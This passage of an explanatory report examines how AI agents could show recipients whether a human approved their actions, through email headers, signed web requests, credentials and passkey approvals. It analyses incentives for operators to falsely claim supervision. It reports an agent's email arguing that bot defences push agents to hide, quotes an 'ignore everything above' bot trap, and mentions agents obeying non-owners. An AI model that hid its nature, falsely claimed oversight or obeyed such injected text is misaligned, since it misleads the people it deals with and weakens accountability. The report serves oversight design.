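2. *Who is responsible for the agent.* *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "traceable identity". People should be able to trace an action to a particular agent, to the person or organisation behind it and to the permission it had.
3. *Whether a human approved this particular action.* Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes two separate signed markers, one for an agent that is acting within its limits and one for an action that a human has approved.
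4. *How to reach a human.* California's AB 3030 requires clinics to explain this in AI-generated messages to patients, and IMDA recommends it for agents in general.
5. *How soon that human will answer.* None of the proposals described here asks for this, but a contact who replies after the potter has fired 400 mugs is of little use to her.

For the mug order, the agent could signal its supervision in three sentences: "An AI agent wrote this email for our café chain. Tom Reyes approved the quantity and price at 10:42 today. To reach a person, call the number on our website, and someone will call you back within one working day."

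The potter can test the promise of a call back herself before she buys any clay. To check the sentence about Reyes, she has to reach him or get evidence from a system that the chain doesn't control. Otherwise, she has to trust the chain.

### Signals in email

A visible line is the easiest signal to add and to understand, but it proves only that the sender's software put it there. The agent could have written it, just as it could write "I checked with the team."

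A mail service can give stronger evidence than the sender can. MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* describes a service that marks every email from its customers' agents with a sentence stating that an AI agent sent it and with a signed header. A header is a line of data that travels with an email and that most mail programs hide. The header names the operator and has a field for "oversight mode". The signature shows that the information came from MultiMail and that nobody has changed it since. The mode describes how the operator has set up the agent, so it might show that someone has to approve outgoing mail, but not whether that person read a particular email.

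*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) defines a standard email header, "Auto-Submitted", that shows whether an automatic process or a human originated a message. One aim was to keep automatic responders from answering each other endlessly. Under this standard, the café chain's agent should mark its first email to the potter "auto-generated" and its answers to her questions "auto-replied". The value "no" means a human originated the message.

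An earlier version came closer to describing supervision. In *The Auto-Submitted, Supersedes and Expires E-mail Headers*, Palme (1997) wanted the header to show whether a message was sent "with or without explicit human control". If a person told a program to join a mailing list and the program wrote the request, the message still counted as human. By that logic, an email that Reyes told his agent to send might also count as human, even if he never saw the text. Palme admitted that an exact line isn't always possible. His warning against assuming anything about a message without the header is still good advice.

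Moore left room for new values, so "approved" could in principle become one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would have to reach consensus on it, though anyone may experiment with private values. Honest labelling also has a small drawback for the agent. In Moore's model, an out-of-office program ignores every message with the header, so a labelled agent wouldn't get the automatic reply saying that the potter is away until Monday.

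A newer proposal, *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), defines an email header called "Agent-of", which marks a message as coming from an agent and lists the email addresses of the humans responsible for that agent. If one agent creates another, the new agent should carry the same addresses. The recipient's mail system has to check that the sending domain signed the header and that the listed addresses belong to that domain. This would stop a stranger from naming Reyes as the owner of a spam agent.

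Beyond that check, the header is "simply a claim by the sender", as Chuang and Gustafsson acknowledge. The listed address could belong to a shared inbox that only the agent reads. The basic header also has no place to record whether anyone approved the email. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it, so mail programs don't have to support it.

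### Signed web requests

An agent that visits a website can sign its requests, as ChatGPT Agent does. A standard called RFC 9421 sets out how to sign web requests in general, and an IETF working group is adapting it for automated visitors under the name Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address.
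2. The agent includes this address in its request and signs the request with the matching secret key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise visitors from that address and admit, limit or block them.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Someone who intercepts a request may be able to reuse its signature on the same website until it expires, because the minimum version of the signature doesn't cover the page or the content of the request. The draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours.

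The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents, and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can already check them.

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let agents describe themselves in more detail, in a public file listing their identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. It would also set up a registry for the file's fields, so someone could propose a field for supervision. But the file describes the agent in general, so it could state a policy such as "a person approves every purchase" but not whether anyone had approved a particular purchase.

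IETF's *AI-Disclosure Header* (2025), another draft, proposes a web header that does describe human review, though of published content rather than actions. It distinguishes "ai-originated" from "machine-generated" content mainly by how much a human reviewed it afterwards. The information is only advisory, so readers would again depend on the honesty of whoever runs the website.

### Identifiers and digital wallets

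In 2024, Chan proposed that companies running agents give them identifiers with further information attached. When an agent makes a payment, for example, the company could send the bank the agent's unique identifier and evidence that it meets certain security standards.

A verifiable credential could carry this information. An issuer checks a claim and signs it, the holder keeps the signed claim in a digital wallet, and anyone who trusts the issuer can check the signature. EU countries are due to offer people such wallets by the end of 2026. *AgentDID* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Its sample credential contains an agent's test results, including a score of 0.75 for using an online shop.

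A score like that could help a merchant judge whether an agent is competent, but not whether anyone supervises it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly says that an identity credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, and that evidence of reliability has to come separately. Evidence of supervision would too. An auditor could issue the café chain a credential stating that its staff review the agent's orders. Like a restaurant's hygiene certificate, it would be evidence of good practice on the day of the inspection.

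*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes other credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner. An IETF draft goes further and would record that a biometric check had confirmed an identified person at a particular moment. Later records of the agent's actions could refer to that check without revealing the person's biometric data. Knowing who was behind an agent would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who never learned who ran the one that attacked him. But the check wouldn't show that the person was still supervising the agent, since Reyes could pass a face scan in January and not look at his agent again until the potter's invoice arrived.

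### Proof that a person approved

Ganesan's design comes closest to showing that a human approved a particular action. It is meant for agents that log in to online services, and nobody has fully built it yet. A separate program that the agent can't control holds the secret keys. The human first signs a list of limits, including the services the agent may use, what it may do there and when its permission expires. Routine actions within these limits need no further approval.

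For riskier actions, such as publishing software, the program sends a summary of the action to the human's phone or another device. The human approves the action with a passkey, a login that typically uses a fingerprint or face scan. The approval covers only that action, so the agent can't reuse it for another. The service can then distinguish an action that a human approved from one that merely stayed within the limits, much as a merchant can with AP2's mandates.

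The separate device is important because without it, a remote service can't distinguish a human's approval from one that the agent produced, as *I-HITL* concludes (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026). Current products offer outsiders little evidence of human approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten systems for running agents in *Approve What, Exactly?* and found that none produced an approval record that a third party could verify.

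*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven newer formats for recording agents' actions that reserve a place for evidence of human authorisation without defining what belongs there. Schrock, who has developed a format for this evidence and so has an interest in its adoption, proposes common rules for all of them. The record would have to lead to the approver's signature, which would have to cover the same action. A bare statement that "a human approved" would not count.

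In *EP Authorization Receipts*, Schrock calls the problem these rules should solve a "verification gap". Customers and regulators currently have to trust logs kept by the operator whose conduct is in question.

The table compares what an outsider can learn from each signal.

| Signal | Is the sender an AI? | Who is responsible? | Did a human approve this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible line in an email | Sender's word | Sender's word | Sender's word |
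| Auto-Submitted header | Sender's word that the message is automatic | Not covered | Not covered |
| Agent-of header | Sender's word | Verified domain, but the sender's word for the person | Not covered |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Signer's word that the visitor is automated | Verified web address of the key | Not covered |
| Credential linking an agent to its owner | Issuer's word | Issuer's word | Not covered |
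| Ganesan's signed approval | Verified by the agent's registered key | Verified by the approver's key | Verified, if the device and software are secure |

Nothing in the last column shows whether the human read what they approved.

### The incentive to lie

Agents have a reason to claim supervision if the claim gets them better treatment. Suppliers might answer an email sooner if they think a manager has read it, and a website might let a supervised agent skip a queue. If nobody can check the claim, unsupervised agents can make it just as easily. Once they all do, recipients can no longer use the claim to tell which agents are supervised.

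To make lying unprofitable, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim

Suppose a false claim is worth $2 to the operator and 1% of false claims are discovered. The penalty then has to be more than $200 to deter false claims, because a 1% chance of a $200 penalty only offsets the $2 gain.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a $2 gain |
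|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than $2,000 |
| 1% | More than $200 |
| 10% | More than $20 |
| 50% | More than $4 |

Blocking the sender is often too weak a penalty to deter lying. If an operator can replace a blocked web domain for $10, it will profit from lying unless recipients detect more than 20% of its false claims. Punishing dishonest agents through Web Bot Auth has the same weakness, since they can abandon one address and publish a key at another.

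The penalty can be smaller if review is cheap. Suppose reading an email costs the operator $1 in staff time. An honest claim then earns $1, while a false one earns $2 minus the expected penalty. With a 1% chance of detection, a penalty above $100 makes reviewing the email the better choice. But if a complicated contract costs $5 to review, an honest operator would send it unreviewed and make no claim, so the penalty would have to exceed $200 to deter a false one. Operators would therefore be most tempted to lie about the messages that take longest to review, which may also be the ones whose mistakes are hardest for recipients to notice.

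Regular audits could make false claims of supervision easier to detect. An online marketplace might ask for the approval records behind one in every hundred orders, and signed approvals would make these records harder to invent afterwards. An operator could still satisfy an auditor by paying someone to approve every order without checking it. To catch this, the marketplace would need to look at how fast that person worked, or add a few deliberately wrong orders to see whether they noticed. Promises about human contact are easier to check, because any recipient can call the number.

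### The agents that wrote to Bruce Schneier

An agent may gain nothing by openly identifying itself. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), Schneier published two emails that appeared to come from autonomous agents. The first sender introduced itself as an instance of Claude and wrote that it had a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

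The agent reported that no identity check had stopped it in 20 hours, because other barriers always came first. Some websites required it to solve picture puzzles, some refused connections from data centres, and one deleted its post because its account was less than a week old. The agent stated at the start of everything it posted that it was an AI, but found that this made no difference: "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403" (the code a website sends when it refuses a request). The agent concluded that such defences encourage agents to hide.

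The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 forms that asked for a written application, eight contained a trap for AI. One trap was an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24. Such a trap can expose a careless agent, but it doesn't give an agent that is willing to identify itself a way to do so.

Some of Schneier's readers sympathised with the first agent's complaint, but one asked how autonomous these agents were and suspected that people were passing off their own odd behaviour as an AI's. Schneier replied that this was possible, though both emails read like AI writing. Both also mention the same website, so they may come from a single operator. As in the MJ Rathbun case, the style suggests who wrote the text but doesn't show whether a person asked for it. The agent also reported its own results,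 from one attempt, and an unknown visitor trying to make money quickly might have had trouble on many websites anyway.

Still, the complaint about incentives is plausible. Every visitor faces the same picture puzzle, whatever they have written in their profile. Web Bot Auth could give honest agents another way to gain access. Under Meunier and Major's draft, a website that refuses an unsigned request can ask the agent for a signature in the same 403 response. The draft leaves each website to decide how it treats agents that comply, so whether signing is worthwhile would depend on the website.

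One of Schneier's readers suggested letting agents pay $0.00001 or solve a small computing task instead of a picture puzzle. A million visits at that price would cost $10. The scheme would give websites a reason to admit agents without relying on what they claim about themselves, but it wouldn't help a website that wants to admit only supervised agents.

### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Carmakers face a similar problem with bystanders, who can't easily tell whether a person or a computer is driving. Since 2019, the engineering organisation SAE International has recommended that cars show turquoise lamps while their automated driving system is on. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that Nevada had approved the lamps for production cars and California for test vehicles. The lamps also help the police, since a driver may be allowed to look away from the road while the system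 is driving.

The lamp has two advantages over a line in an email. The car switches it on and off as the driving mode changes, so the driver doesn't have to remember to. The manufacturer also designs the lamp and needs official approval for it, so an individual driver has little opportunity to lie. A mail service that automatically labels all agents' emails has some of the same advantages.

But a lamp can mislead people if its meaning varies. In China, several carmakers have fitted turquoise lamps that light up during assisted driving, when the driver must still watch the road. A pedestrian who sees one may think that nobody is watching. The phrase "human in the loop" can mislead people in the same way, because its meaning also varies.

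Two studies of pedestrians, neither of which tested turquoise lamps, suggest that such signals may change behaviour less than their designers hope. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and observed 67 people who encountered the apparently empty car. People noticed that they couldn't see a driver but generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing as they were about to step out. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested displays on the front of a vehicle, including one that advised pedestrians whether to cross. Many participants thought driverless vehicles should have displays, but they mostly relied on familiar cues such as the vehicle's distance.

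Pedestrians can safely ignore a lamp because they can see whether a car is slowing down. The potter has no comparable way to see whether the agent is making a mistake, so a reliable signal might be more useful to her. But the studies suggest that people who say they want a signal may not use it.

### Objections to a supervision signal

People may stop noticing supervision labels if they see them everywhere. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many approval prompts, and recipients could likewise start to ignore a notice on every email. Mail programs could reduce the problem by reading a hidden header and alerting the recipient only when it matters. The potter, for example, might choose to see a warning when an order above 1,000 euros arrives without human approval. This would require a common format for describing supervision, which Auto-Submitted doesn't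 provide.

A signal can also reveal too much about the operator. A list of approvals with names and times would show when Reyes works and what he is responsible for. Chan warns that information about agents can expose their users to surveillance, and that services might admit only agents from approved companies, leaving users with agents that don't suit their needs. He suggests limiting such measures to high-stakes areas or collecting less detail. Schrock's format would let a company withhold the approver's name until someone needs it, but the approval wouldn't count as evidence before then. For most emails, the company's name and a shared address that a person reads should be enough.

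Chan's identifiers and a mail service's label would each miss some agents, because people can run agents on their own computers, where no company can attach anything. Chan suggests that a bank or another service could require a signature before dealing with such an agent. A potter could also refuse unsigned orders, but she might lose customers who have done nothing wrong.

Security is a more serious concern. A fraudster who reads "nobody is checking this agent" in an email learns where to send a false invoice or a hidden instruction. Moore gave a similar warning in 2004 about out-of-office replies, which may reach attackers as well as colleagues. The danger is real, since the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners. But secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker can send the same false invoice to a thousand companies and see which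 agents pay it.

An operator can reduce the risk by telling people only about the action that affects them. The potter needs to know that nobody has approved her order, but not that the purchasing office is empty until Monday. She needs to know this only when the agent asks her to do something, so the chain has no reason to publish it on its website.

Supervision can also change during a task. Staufer and colleagues note that the same product can require a user's involvement at one moment and work alone at the next. A general statement such as "a person supervises this agent" could become false as soon as Reyes leaves his desk, while "Tom Reyes approved this order at 10:42" remains true, provided the signature covers the exact text of the order. If the agent then changed 40 mugs to 400, the approval would no longer match the order, and the potter's software could warn her.

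Information about who is responsible can go out of date as well. The Singapore Consensus asks organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials when it keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. They could let the credentials expire, transfer them to someone else or require a new authorisation. If Reyes left the café chain and nobody made that decision, the agent could keep ordering mugs with his address in the Agent-of header.
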